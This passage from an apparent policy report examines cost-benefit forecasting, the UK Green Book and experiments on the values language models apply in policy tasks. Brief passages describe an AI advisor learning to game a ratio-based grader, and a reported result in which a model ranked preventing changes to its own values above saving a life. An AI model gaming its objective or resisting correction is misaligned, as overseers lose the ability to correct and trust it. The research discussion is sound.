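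The evidence on benefits is weaker. Resources for the Future, a research institute, later reviewed 22 forecasts of regulatory benefits. According to a Cato Institute article, ten were at least 25% too high, six were roughly accurate and six were too low. The difference between ten overestimates and six underestimates could easily be due to chance.

These comparisons can show the direction of an error and often its cause, but they cover only rules that somebody chose to study afterwards. Agencies have little reason to commission such studies, which may embarrass them. Even the "actual" cost is partly an estimate, because nobody can observe what firms would have spent without the rule.

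### What public projects cost

For railways, dams and other public projects, forecasts usually err in the opposite direction. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, found that costs were generally higher than forecast and benefits lower across 2,062 public investments of eight types. Dams went over budget by an average of at least 85%. Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that a typical forecast overstates the benefit-cost ratio by between 50% and 200%, depending on the type of project. A forecast ratio of 2 would then mean an actual ratio between 0.67 and 1.33.

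Only 327 of the projects had data on both costs and benefits. The costs cover construction, and the benefits are measured by first-year use, such as the number of passengers. A railway that attracts more passengers later would therefore look worse than it is. A project could also be a good investment despite the errors, since one with a forecast benefit-cost ratio of 4 would still return twice its cost if that ratio were overstated by 100%. The data are stronger evidence that the forecasts are unreliable than that cost-benefit analysis "is broken", as the subtitle claims.

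The people who supply cost estimates have different incentives in regulation and in public works. Regulated firms provide much of the cost data for new rules and complain publicly if an agency's estimate is too low, but they have little reason to correct one that is too high. A public project's promoters and builders both want it approved. Harrington and colleagues cite Robert Moses, who ran public works in New York from the 1920s to the 1960s. He reportedly gave legislators low estimates on purpose, then asked for more money once construction had started and they were too embarrassed to stop it.

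### Deception or selection?

Flyvbjerg has argued that honest mistakes would be as likely to make a project look too expensive as too cheap, so a consistent bias must come from optimism or deliberate misrepresentation. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) proved in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that selection can also produce this bias. Governments tend to approve projects with good forecasts, and a forecast is more likely to be good if its error is favourable. The approved projects will then disappoint on average even if the forecasts for all the candidates were unbiased.

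Suppose the true net benefit is £20 million for half of all proposed projects and zero for the other half. Each forecast is equally likely to be £10 million too high, exactly right or £10 million too low.

| Projects the government approves | Average forecast | Average outcome | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | £10 million | £10 million | £0 |
| Forecast of at least £10 million | £17.5 million | £15 million | £2.5 million |
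| Forecast of at least £20 million | £25 million | £20 million | £5 million |
| Forecast of £30 million | £30 million | £20 million | £10 million |

If a government responds to the shortfall by making its test stricter, the shortfall will grow. But the approved projects are still better than the average candidate. Eliasson and Fosgerau also found this in simulations using 461 road and rail proposals that had competed for places in a Swedish investment plan. They added random errors to the costs and benefits and picked the 100 projects with the highest benefit-cost ratios. Even with large errors, those projects were much better than a random choice.

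This means we can't tell from an average overrun how much of the error was deliberate. Deception may still have played a part, and Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that there is substantial evidence of it.

The size of an overrun also depends on which forecast a researcher starts from. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed Swedish projects through successive national plans. Estimated costs rose by almost 60% on average between a project's first appearance in a plan and when it was ready to build. Estimates for half of the projects rose by 20% or less, so a minority accounted for most of the increase. After the final go-ahead, the average overrun was only 4% across 276 finished projects.

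Sweden's government rarely cancels a project once it has entered the plan, so the early estimate determines what gets built, even though the formal decision is based on a later and better one. Eliasson regards this as the root problem. It also encourages everyone involved to let costs rise, because landowners and local councils can demand expensive additions to a project that the government is unlikely to cancel.

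### The Green Book's correction for optimism

The Treasury requires analysts to correct their estimates for optimism. When they base the correction on the average error in similar past projects, forecasters call the method reference class forecasting. If comparable railways have cost on average 40% more than their promoters said, an estimate of £100 million becomes £140 million.

The method corrects for honest optimism, lying and selection without anyone having to work out which caused the earlier errors, as long as the new forecast resembles the old ones. That condition may fail once promoters know about the correction. A promoter who expects officials to add 40% can submit £80 million instead of £100 million, and the corrected figure will be £112 million. An honest promoter who submits the true cost of £140 million will see it raised to £196 million. So the correction can reward promoters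 for underestimating costs, unless officials keep updating the percentage and somebody independent checks the original estimate. Flyvbjerg and Bester also want to give forecasters incentives to be accurate.

Eliasson cites a 2021 study which found that British cost overruns fell after the government introduced reference class forecasting. That doesn't show that the method saved money, because overruns are measured against the budget, and a bigger budget reduces them even if projects cost just as much as before. To show savings, a study would have to find that projects became cheaper or that the government chose better ones.

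If officials rank railways by benefit-cost ratio, adding the same percentage to every railway's estimated cost cannot improve their choice between railways, because the order stays the same. For example, ratios of 3 and 2 might become 2.1 and 1.4. The correction can still help officials set a realistic budget, reject projects whose costs exceed their benefits, and compare railways with other types of project whose cost estimates have smaller average errors.

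### Does the analysis change decisions?

Accurate analysis helps little if nobody acts on it. In 2006, after 25 years of American cost-benefit requirements, Shapiro's *Politics and Regulatory Policy Analysis* found little empirical evidence for either supporters' or critics' accounts of what the requirements do. Administrations of both parties have kept them, but Fraas and Morgenstern report in *Identifying the analytical implications of alternative regulatory philosophies* that some scholars think this support is superficial.

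Many of the analyses were also incomplete. In *How Well Does the U.S. Government Do Benefit-Cost Analysis?* (2007), Robert Hahn and Patrick Dudley used a checklist to review analyses from the Reagan, first Bush and Clinton administrations. More than 70% gave no figure for net benefits. The checklist measures whether an analysis contains the required information, but not whether the information is right or whether an official read it.

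Shapiro and Morrall (2012), in *The triumph of regulatory politics*, tested for influence more directly. They compared the amount of information in the analyses of 109 economically significant US rules issued between 2000 and 2009 with the rules' net benefits. They found little relationship, and the politics surrounding a rule predicted its net benefits better. As they explain in *Appreciating the Politics Inside Benefit-Cost Analysis* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), they treated a rule as more political if it attracted many public comments or came out in the last six months of an administration. Net benefits were above the median for 17 of the 25 rules with few comments and ordinary timing, and below the median for 30 of the 44 rules with many comments or late timing.

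Both authors had worked in the White House office that reviews these analyses, and they describe the result as disappointing. Analysis could still be useful despite this result. Suppose a thorough analysis adds $50 million to any rule's net benefits, but agencies thoroughly analyse only the difficult rules, which would otherwise be worth $50 million less than the easy ones. Both groups would then have the same net benefits, and comparing them would not reveal the effect of the analysis.

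A positive relationship would have been just as hard to interpret. An agency with skilled staff, good data and little political pressure may produce both a thorough analysis and a good rule, without one causing the other. The finding about politics has a similar problem, since a rule may attract comments because it is bad.

The net benefits in the study are also the agencies' own forecasts, so an agency that left out some of the costs would appear to have written a better rule. In a possible sign of this, Shapiro and Morrall found that rules with small positive net benefits, between zero and $100 million, had thinner analyses than rules with higher or lower net benefits. They suggest that agencies under pressure to show a benefit may have analyzed these rules less carefully. Another possibility is that these rules were simpler and needed less analysis.

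Comparing finished rules also misses any changes that analysis prompted earlier. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of 12 rules in which agencies made cost-saving changes to every rule during its development. Some such changes come from an agency's own analysis or from White House reviewers, and others come from industry lobbying. To get a clearer answer, a government could randomly choose which proposals get a full analysis early, while officials can still change them, and then have independent evaluators measure the results.

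### How one ratio took over in Britain

Under British guidance, officials have long been supposed to judge proposals on more than one number. Yet the Treasury's 2020 review of the Green Book found that they relied too heavily on the benefit-cost ratio, and its 2025 review found that they still did. The 2025 review followed years of complaints that the Green Book was holding back investment outside London and the south-east of England.

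A ratio can also give a different answer from the net benefit it is meant to summarise. Suppose a council could relieve the same traffic problem with a bypass or a railway:

| | Bypass | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | £60 million | £300 million |
| Costs | £20 million | £200 million |
| Benefit-cost ratio | 3 | 1.5 |
| Net benefit | £40 million | £100 million |
| Ratio if costs are 40% higher | 2.1 | 1.1 |
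| Net benefit if costs are 40% higher | £32 million | £20 million |

The bypass has twice the railway's ratio of benefits to costs, but the railway's net benefit is £60 million higher. The railway costs £180 million more and brings £240 million more in benefits, so it is the better choice unless the extra money would do more good elsewhere. If the government had only £200 million, and ten towns each needed a similar bypass, ten bypasses would bring a net benefit of £400 million, compared with £100 million for the railway. The ratio is more useful when many projects compete for a fixed budget, and net benefit is more useful for choosing between versions of one scheme when money is available.

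The railway's lead depends on the cost forecast. If both schemes overrun by 40%, the bypass is ahead on either measure. An official who used net benefit without correcting for optimism would therefore tend to favour the larger scheme too often.

#### The 2026 changes

The UK Treasury's February 2026 edition of the Green Book defines value for money as a "balanced judgement" about the best use of public resources. Officials must weigh whether the proposal meets its objectives, its priced and unpriced effects, its cost to the public sector, who gains and loses, and the risks. A new summary table sets these out side by side for each option. The new edition rejects fixed thresholds for the benefit-cost ratio and limits its use to comparing options with the same objective, so officials should not use it to choose between a hospital and a railway.

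That limit prevents some bad comparisons, but the bypass and the railway have the same objective, so the ratio could still mislead officials comparing them. They also need to see the net benefit.

HM Treasury published a progress report in June 2026, a year after the second review. The new Green Book is more than 40% shorter than the old one. Liverpool, Birmingham, Port Talbot and Plymouth were testing business cases that assess together all the projects a place needs, because a housing scheme may be worth more if a railway serves it. The independent review of the discount rate was complete, but the Treasury had not yet produced its promised guidance on how much detail a business case needs.

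Since June 2025, departments have had to publish the business case for each major project within four months of Treasury approval. Five departments had published 14 business cases between them, but others had published none of those they should have. Until more are published, outsiders cannot check whether officials have stopped relying on the ratio.

The progress report mostly lists guidance that HM Treasury has issued, and the Treasury concedes that new guidance "does not change the way decisions are made on its own". Comparing decisions made before and after February 2026 would provide better evidence. If officials still approve most proposals with a ratio just above two and reject most of those just below it, the new definition has changed little.

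The British record suggests that a sound written objective is not enough. Officials had one, but the ratio was easier to compare and defend. Developers of an AI policy advisor might likewise put the full definition of value for money in its instructions, then grade its training answers by their benefit-cost ratios because a computer can check those easily. The advisor would learn to raise the ratio and could sacrifice whatever the ratio leaves out, as in the river-budget example.

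### What an AI advisor would learn from past analyses

Developers may also train an advisor on old appraisals, or grade it by how closely its answers match them. Suppose a railway's promoter forecasts a cost of £100 million, but railways of this kind usually cost 40% more than forecast, and this one will cost £140 million. A developer who grades advisors against the official business case will give full marks to one that predicts £100 million and mark down one that correctly predicts £140 million.

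Telling the system to add 40% to every cost estimate would not solve this. It would improve forecasts for railways but worsen them for regulations, where official estimates of total cost have more often been too high. It could also correct for optimism twice, because many British appraisals already include a correction. An estimate already raised from £100 million to £140 million would become £196 million. Before using an old figure, the advisor needs information about who supplied it and how analysts have adjusted it.

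Grading forecasts against outcomes is better, but outcomes arrive slowly and exist only for projects that governments approved. A system trained only on these outcomes would get no evidence about which rejected projects would have gone well. Developers could reduce the problem by keeping every forecast, including those for rejected options, and paying independent estimators to re-examine a random sample of them.

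An advisor that searches many options would also make the selection problem worse. Suppose every option has a true net benefit of zero, and the advisor's forecasts are unbiased, with errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of £10 million. On average, the option that looks best will have this forecast:

| Options searched | Average forecast for the top option | True net benefit |
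|---|---|---|
| 1 | £0 | £0 |
| 10 | £15 million | £0 |
| 100 | £25 million | £0 |
| 1,000 | £32 million | £0 |

The advisor's forecasts are honest and individually unbiased, but officials who always receive the top option will be disappointed nearly every time. A statistical correction can help. If half of the variation between forecasts comes from error, an option that looks £20 million better than the average for its type should count as about £10 million better. Estimating the share that comes from error requires comparing earlier forecasts with outcomes. The advisor should apply the correction before it ranks the options, because forecasts for unfamiliar projects contain more error and need a larger one.

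## Experiments: what values AI models apply

If officials ask an AI policy advisor to rank policies without giving it any weights, the ranking will still imply some. Researchers can estimate those weights from the system's choices, much as economists estimate the value of a statistical life from the wages people accept for dangerous jobs. Most such experiments test general-purpose language models. Two earlier projects, from 2022, started with an explicit objective, so they show more clearly how an objective leads to a policy.

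### Two systems with a stated objective

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained an AI planner to set income tax in a simulated economy. Four or ten AI agents gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. Each learned to maximise the welfare it got from after-tax income, minus the effort of working. The planner chose a tax rate for each income bracket and shared the revenue equally. In one version, it maximised equality multiplied by productivity. A policy that lowers productivity by 10% scores higher on that objective if it raises equality by more than about 11%.

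With four agents, the planner's tax scored 12% higher on this objective than the Saez tax, a leading formula from economic theory. The planner taxed incomes between 39 and 160 coins most heavily and the brackets on either side most lightly. Zheng and colleagues could not give an intuitive explanation of the planner's tax schedules, so a minister would have trouble defending one in public.

Another version maximised the agents' average welfare, weighted by the inverse of their pre-tax income. With ten agents, this objective produced a different tax schedule, with higher rates overall. The objective also affected which existing tax did better, since the Saez tax always beat a stylised US federal income tax on weighted welfare but often lost to it on equality times productivity.

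The weighted version adjusts for income twice, because an agent's welfare already rises more slowly as the agent gets richer. Weighting by inverse income in effect adds about 1 to the elasticity of marginal utility. That would raise the Green Book's weight for someone with half the reference income from 2.5 to 4.9.

High earners in the simulation learned to move income between years to pay less tax, and the planner still improved on the alternatives. But the simulation had only a few agents building houses, far simpler than a real economy, and Zheng and colleagues did not consider the results ready for real policy. Salesforce, the company behind the project, later applied the method to pandemics. Its paper *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist* repeats a consultancy's warning that simulations have "a veneer of precision and objectivity", and that officials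 could adjust one until it justified the policy they wanted.

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) avoided choosing a welfare function by training a system to win votes. Groups of four people played an investment game for real money. Each round, one player received 10 coins, and the other three received equal amounts of up to 10 coins each. Contributions to a common fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided the fund among the players.

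Suppose the richest player puts in 5 of 10 coins, and the others each put in both of their 2 coins. Three standard rules would divide the resulting 17.6 coins as follows:

| Rule | Richest player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of their own coins put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The system was trained on simulated players that imitated people in earlier games. It arrived at a rule similar to the third, but returned almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half of their coins. People who had played under both the system's rule and an alternative gave the system's rule 66.2% of the vote against equal shares, 60.8% against the second rule and 54.5% against the third. At the most unequal starting point, it got 47.4% against the third rule, too close to an even split to show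 which rule people preferred.

The researchers also trained a system on simulated players who cared only about their own returns. When starting amounts were unequal, its rule gave most of the money to the three poorer players, so the richest player stopped contributing and everyone ended up worse off. Winning over a selfish majority in a simulation was therefore a poor guide to what real people would support.

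A voting objective can let a majority exploit a minority. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding protections to the objective, but someone would then have to choose those protections. The players also voted after ten rounds under each rule, but nobody can try out a drinking-water limit for 30 years before voting on it, and some of the people it would protect have not been born. Koster and colleagues present the method as a way to develop proposals and reject "AI government".

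### How language models share out work

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested 20 language models as allocators of work. Each model assigned tasks, one at a time, to 12 recipients, which were smaller language models of varying ability. The tasks were maths problems and factual questions, arranged in 63 sequences of 50. The benchmark treats each assigned task as a job, and so as a gain in the recipient's welfare. Its score is

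score = (1 − Gini coefficient) × (tasks solved ÷ cost)

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the model distributed the tasks, from 0 if everyone received the same number to 1 if one recipient received them all. Cost depends on the length of the recipients' answers.

The researchers compared the models with simple rules. The last two columns below apply different formulas to the published averages. The published scores do not exactly equal fairness times efficiency, presumably because the researchers averaged across sequences.

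| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Published score | Efficiency × √fairness | Efficiency × fairness² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 35.8 |
| Recipients with the best record | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 | 61.1 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 | 41.5 | 19.0 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 | 30.6 | 22.6 |
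| GPT-5-High, the worst model | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 | 28.5 | 7.6 |

Two simple rules beat all 20 models, and choosing at random beat 15 of them. Skill at conversation did not help much. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro tied for first on a popular chat leaderboard but came 19th here.

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models strongly favour efficiency over equality. Their figures only partly support this. Every model distributed the tasks less equally than random assignment would have, but none reached 60% of the efficiency achieved by the rule that assigned tasks according to recipients' records. A system that aimed only to maximise output should have done much better.

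The top-ranked chat models relied heavily on the ability ratings they received at the start, even when results contradicted them. The models could also see only the three most recent turns of history. Some of the inequality may therefore reflect poor information rather than a preference for efficiency.

The benchmark's score is a debatable social welfare function. The rule based on past records wins easily if fairness counts for less, as in the square-root column, but if fairness counts for more, it ties for last and random choice beats the best model. The formula also ignores who benefits from the solved tasks, though those benefits are usually why a government pays for work.

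Prompts also changed the results. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Across the ten models they tested, offering rewards for equal distributions or threatening penalties for unequal ones raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by 6 to 7 points. Appeals to fairness as a norm or a value raised it by only 0.02 to 0.03. An official might shorten an advisor's answers to save time or money without expecting this to change who gets the work.

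### How models divide a social budget

In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) used a task closer to government. They told GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 that they were public policy experts and asked each to divide Spain's $390 billion social budget and Germany's $1.2 trillion social budget. The prompt described each country's main problems and listed 12 spending areas, split into 72 categories. Each model answered six times per country, for a total of 48 budgets across the four models.

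The models gave pensions and older people about 15% of the money, compared with 40% to 45% in reality. In Spain, that would cut about $106 billion from pensions. The models also gave housing roughly four times its actual share. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models reflect public debate, where housing and unemployment get more attention than pensions.

The prompt may explain much of the pattern. Pensions had only 5 of the 72 categories, while housing had 7 and health 11. A model that simply gave every category the same amount would have produced the last column:

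| Area | Approximate actual share | Average across the models | Equal split across categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 40–45% | 14–15% | 6.9% |
| Health | 25–30% | 18.6% | 15.3% |
| Employment | 5–6% | 11.2% | 9.7% |
| Housing | 1–3% | 8.7% | 9.7% |

In all four areas, the models' averages are closer to the equal split than to the actual budget. If the list had contained 20 kinds of pension and one kind of housing, the models might have appeared to favour older people. The models also had to fund education from the same total, but the breakdown used for the actual shares leaves education out. This exaggerates the gap for pensions, though the gap is too large for education alone to explain.

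The actual budget is not a measure of the right priorities either, because it reflects pension promises made over decades. A good adviser might recommend moving away from it, but an adviser who cuts almost two-thirds of pension spending without mentioning those promises has not made a serious proposal.

The differences between models are easier to interpret, since all four received the same list. For Spain, Claude gave pensions 25.6% and GPT-4o gave them 7.9%, a difference of about $69 billion. Claude's six answers were close together, so chance does not explain the difference. DeepSeek was less consistent on health, giving it anywhere from 7% to 24% of the Spanish budget. GPT-4o and DeepSeek each proposed nearly the same budget for both countries, even though the prompt described different problems.

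A government that chose its AI supplier on price could therefore unintentionally change the advice it receives about pensions. Officials might not correct for the bias. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán cite experiments in which people who discussed a budget with a politically biased model shifted their allocations towards the model's position, largely without noticing.

### Exchange rates between lives

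In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for values that models would not state openly. They repeatedly made a model choose between two outcomes by answering only "A" or "B", and swapped the order of the outcomes to reduce the effect of position. They then found the scores, or utilities, that best predicted its choices.

To compare lives in different countries, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people:

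utility = a × ln(N) + b

The curves imply an exchange rate. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* quotes a rate of roughly 20 American lives to one Nigerian life for the same model.

In the 1995 dispute over climate damage, economists had valued lives in rich countries at up to 15 times as much as lives in poor ones. GPT-4o mostly ranks lives in poor countries above lives in rich ones, but equity weights cannot justify its ranking, because it also values lives in Japan and the United States differently, and both countries are rich.

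A modest error in the fitted curves can cause a large error in the number of lives, because the formula is exponential. If two countries' curves have the same slope, a, the exchange rate is e^(d/a), where d is the gap between their b values. With a slope of 1, a gap of 2.3 gives an exchange rate of ten lives for one, while half that gap gives 3.2 for one.

The question of which state of the world the model would prefer was also ambiguous, because it did not specify that choosing to save one group meant letting the other die. A model could have treated the options as two pieces of news and picked the better one.

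Requiring an answer can also make a model appear to have a preference it lacks. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that GPT-4o valued the lives equally when it was allowed to say it was indifferent. In their other tests, trivial changes, such as reversing the order of a rating scale, often moved models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the option of answering "equal preference" or "depends". When asked to state a preference, they chose one of these answers in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

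Defenders of Mazeika and colleagues could reply that an advisor has to break ties whenever it ranks policies, so a preference that appears only when a model is pressed to choose can still affect people. That is a good reason to test for it, but a tie-breaker is much less harmful than an exchange rate. A system that used nationality only to break ties would choose 100 Japanese lives over 100 American ones, but not over 101. A system that valued one Japanese life as much as ten American ones would choose 100 Japanese lives over 900 American ones. Officials can find out whether a system has a tie-breaker or an exchange rate by asking it to choose between groups of unequal size and stating what happens to the people in each group.

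#### The same life in a different document

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these values depend on what the model is writing. Five models chose between outcomes while drafting a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such context. The study collected more than 1.2 million choices, including those from a separate test of preferences between countries.

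The models ranked the 50 outcomes in similar orders in every context, with an average correlation of 0.96, but their exchange rates between outcomes varied across contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. The rate between money and a human life varied by a factor of 1.89.

Suppose an advisor valued a statistical life at $10 million in one document and $18.9 million in another. At a 7% discount rate, the drinking-water rule would have a net cost of $104 million in the first document and a net benefit of $337 million in the second. The study's figure is a ratio of utilities, so applying it to dollar values assumes that each extra dollar adds the same utility.

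Some changes affected which outcome ranked higher. When writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI system's own values above preventing one death. It did so for none of the regions when the context was a news article or a Reddit post, or when there was no context.

The version with no context was often an outlier, so asking a model bare questions does not reveal its "real" values. Trhlik and colleagues did not test legal or policy documents, and they could not tell whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what users expected. Either change would matter to an official who asked for both a technical analysis and a press release.

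### Prices and patience

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) estimated willingness to pay, the measure cost-benefit analysis relies on most. In 240 cases, they asked models to choose between hotel rooms for a user, then estimated how much each feature and the price affected the choice. If a harbour view raises a room's score by 0.6 and each extra HK$100 lowers it by 0.2, the implied willingness to pay for the view is HK$300.

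The larger models generally implied higher values than those found in a study of real hotel guests. The values rose when the models were told that the user was on a business trip or had previously chosen expensive rooms, and fell when the user was described as a student or the models were given cheap examples. Adjusting values this way is sensible when booking a hotel, but in a policy analysis it could make clean air seem less valuable in a poor district, which would bring back the income-based values that equity weights are meant to correct. Several smaller models gave unusable results, including a preference for paying more.

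*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether models' answers about flights, flats and hotel rooms could all come from one set of dollar values. For example, if a model's answers imply that one flight is worth $50 more than a second, and the second $30 more than a third, they should also imply that the first is worth $80 more than the third. The answers fail the test. An analyst who asked a model for the same value in two ways could therefore get two different net benefits.

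There is less evidence on discounting. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different amount in 1 to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers much better than the constant rate in an ordinary present-value formula. On a hyperbolic curve, the weight on a payment after t years is 1 ÷ (1 + kt). If k is 10% a year, a benefit in 100 years keeps 9% of its weight, compared with 0.007% at a constant 10%. An advisor that discounted this way could also reverse its own decisions as time passed, as can happen when a government restarts the UK's declining schedule of discount rates.

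Mazeika and colleagues infer that such models give considerable weight to the future. But the experiment covered only five years, so it doesn't show that the same curve continues for a century. Reusens and colleagues cite another study that found language models less patient than people. Freeman and Groom rejected small personal payments as a guide to how people want governments to treat later generations, and that objection applies equally to models.

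### From a multiple-choice test to policy advice

These experiments are most relevant to an advisor that ranks many options quickly without stated weights. They can show that a system treats similar people differently, or that its ranking depends on wording. They are much less informative about an advisor that is given the Green Book, the evidence and a specified discount rate, and has to show its calculations.

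Even a consistent ranking may not predict what a system does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking for each model and subject correctly predicted 94% of the choices set aside for testing, and 92% of those about policy. Yet the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. Evaluators therefore have reason to examine an advisor's actual work, whether its answers to forced choices are alarming or reassuring.

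Policy benchmarks do not yet fill the gap. *POLIS-Bench* (2025) argues that existing tests do not adequately cover reasoning about competing values. *PolicyLLM* (2026) tests how well models understand public policy, and finds that models that score higher on a general reasoning test tend to do worse. None of the experiments described here requires a model to carry out a full cost-benefit analysis or estimates the model's equity weights.

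A more useful test would give an advisor realistic policy briefs and vary one number until its recommendation changed. The switching points would reveal its weights:

| Switching point | Implied weight |
|---|---|
| It accepts a $50 million rule once the rule prevents 4 deaths | Value of a statistical life of $12.5 million |
| It ranks 4 deaths prevented now equal to 8 prevented in 35 years | Discount rate of 2% |
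| It ranks $10 million for people on half the median income equal to $25 million for people on the median | Elasticity of 1.3 |

Testers would need to repeat this with different wording, document types and option orders. If the switching points moved, testers could not report a single set of weights for the advisor.

Officials can look up published weights without running any such experiment. For example, *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) gives a pure time preference of 0.20% and an elasticity of 1.24 for a near-term discount rate of 2%. Under the Ramsey rule, these parameters produce that rate when growth is about 1.45%. A critic who prefers a pure time preference of 0.5% can change that one number and get a discount rate of 2.3%.

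Official weights also change. The social cost of carbon has changed between administrations by far more than the factor of 1.89 that Trhlik and colleagues found for the value of a life. But each official value has a date and a responsible office, and courts and voters can challenge it. A language model's implied value can change between two documents written on the same afternoon, with no record of the change.

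Mazeika and colleagues tried to replace a model's default values with those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and report that this reduced the model's political bias, including in new scenarios. The citizens were simulated from US census profiles, so no real assembly had approved the values. A government that already has official weights can put them in the advisor's instructions and use the switching-point test to check that the advisor follows them. The government would need to repeat the test whenever the supplier updated the model.

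## Deployed systems: AI in government analysis today

A government can check whether an AI advisor follows its official weights only if it has given the advisor those weights. Few of the systems now in use seem to have any. Current systems mostly search, summarise and draft documents, and where anyone has described the standard a system applies, it is a checklist, a legal test or a list of priorities. None of these specifies how much weight to give a death prevented in thirty years or a pound received by a poor household. Many of the more ambitious uses are still only planned.

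### A British trial

The Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), which scrutinises the assessments behind new UK regulations, tested AI tools on its own work for several months. The tools produced usable minutes, searched hundreds of past opinions faster and more thoroughly than staff could, and wrote acceptable first drafts of routine documents. But they could not find the critical weaknesses in a department's analysis.

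They could check whether an assessment followed the Green Book's method, but not whether its assumptions were defensible. If a British department proposed the drinking-water rule, such a check would catch a wrong discount rate but miss an assumption that the equipment would prevent four deaths a year when the evidence pointed to two. At a 3% discount rate, that assumption would make a net loss of $208 million look like a net benefit of $184 million.

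The committee also had trouble setting the tool's severity. It wrote a master prompt that drafts opinions in the committee's style, but a harsh version objected to everything and a lenient one missed real gaps. If 20 of 100 assessments had a serious flaw, a harsh version that flagged 90 would still leave staff reading nearly all of them, and a lenient version that flagged 10 would miss at least half of the flawed ones. The committee found that the right severity depended on the quality of the assessment, so no single setting would work for all.

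The committee published no error rates, and it used 2025 tools. Newer models may be much better at spotting weak assumptions. The committee could test this by planting known flaws in old assessments and counting how many a current model catches. Any model would still have some difficulty, because whether an assumption is defensible often depends on facts about the policy that nobody has written down.

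The committee is considering two further uses. One is to train a system on its past opinions, though it isn't sure whether this would make the analysis more rigorous or only better at imitating the style of those opinions. The other is to let departments get AI feedback before they formally submit an assessment. This could catch simple errors early, but departments could also learn to game the review. If a flawed assessment had a 20% chance of passing on each independent attempt, a department that tried ten times would have an 89% chance of passing at least once. Letting the committee see every attempt would remove most of the temptation to do this.

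### AI in US rulemaking

The US government's 2025 AI inventory lists 3,611 uses, 445 of them "high-impact", according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026). Those totals cover everything agencies do, so they don't show how often AI affects a regulation.

One established use of AI is sorting public comments on proposed rules. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports a proposal, opposes it or is neutral, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). But an agency has to answer significant comments, and a single comment with new evidence can matter more than thousands of statements of support. A tool that handled 99% of 10,000 comments correctly would still get 100 wrong, and one of those might contain the only study of a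 contaminant's effect on children.

The Department of Transportation wants to use Google's Gemini model to draft its rules. At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, attendees told ProPublica. But the notice Gemini produced there appeared to lack the text of the regulation itself. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, later described a goal of 30 days from an idea to a draft ready for White House review. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. A staff member said the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule but had not yet published it.

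Zerzan expected Gemini to write a draft in no more than 20 minutes, but checking one takes far longer. The explanation that accompanied the 2024 limit on fine particles ran to about 200 pages. Someone who checked ten pages an hour would need 20 hours, which is 60 times Zerzan's upper estimate for drafting. The department has meanwhile lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff, including more than 100 lawyers.

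Ascher (2026), who works for the advocacy group Governing for Impact, proposes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that agencies use no more AI text than their staff can properly review. Ascher would also keep AI away from tasks where checking the answer takes as much effort as producing it. For example, a lawyer can check a rule against one court decision, but can't easily check a claim that it fits all of them. By this test, calculating net benefit from inputs that officials supply is a good task for AI.

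#### A tool for repealing rules

SweetREX, a tool built mainly on Gemini, came closer to making policy. James Goodwin and Arvind Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, describe it in *FAR from the APA*, published in Notice & Comment. The Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, used SweetREX to review more than 1,000 sections of federal housing rules. It also reportedly used the tool to write all of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's deregulatory rules. Staff who disagreed with the tool's recommendations had to justify it in writing.

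That requirement matters even if the tool is usually right. Suppose it wrongly recommends repealing 100 of 1,000 sections, and each objection takes two hours to write. Objecting to all 100 would take one person five weeks, while accepting them would take no time.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, reports that SweetREX would choose rules to repeal using criteria derived from the president's instruction to rescind those that agency heads consider unlawful. These criteria are the closest any of these American tools comes to a stated objective, and they don't include costs or benefits. The administration's goal of eliminating half of all federal rules is a different objective. If 10% of rules were unlawful, a tool that had to meet that goal would recommend repealing four lawful rules for every unlawful one.

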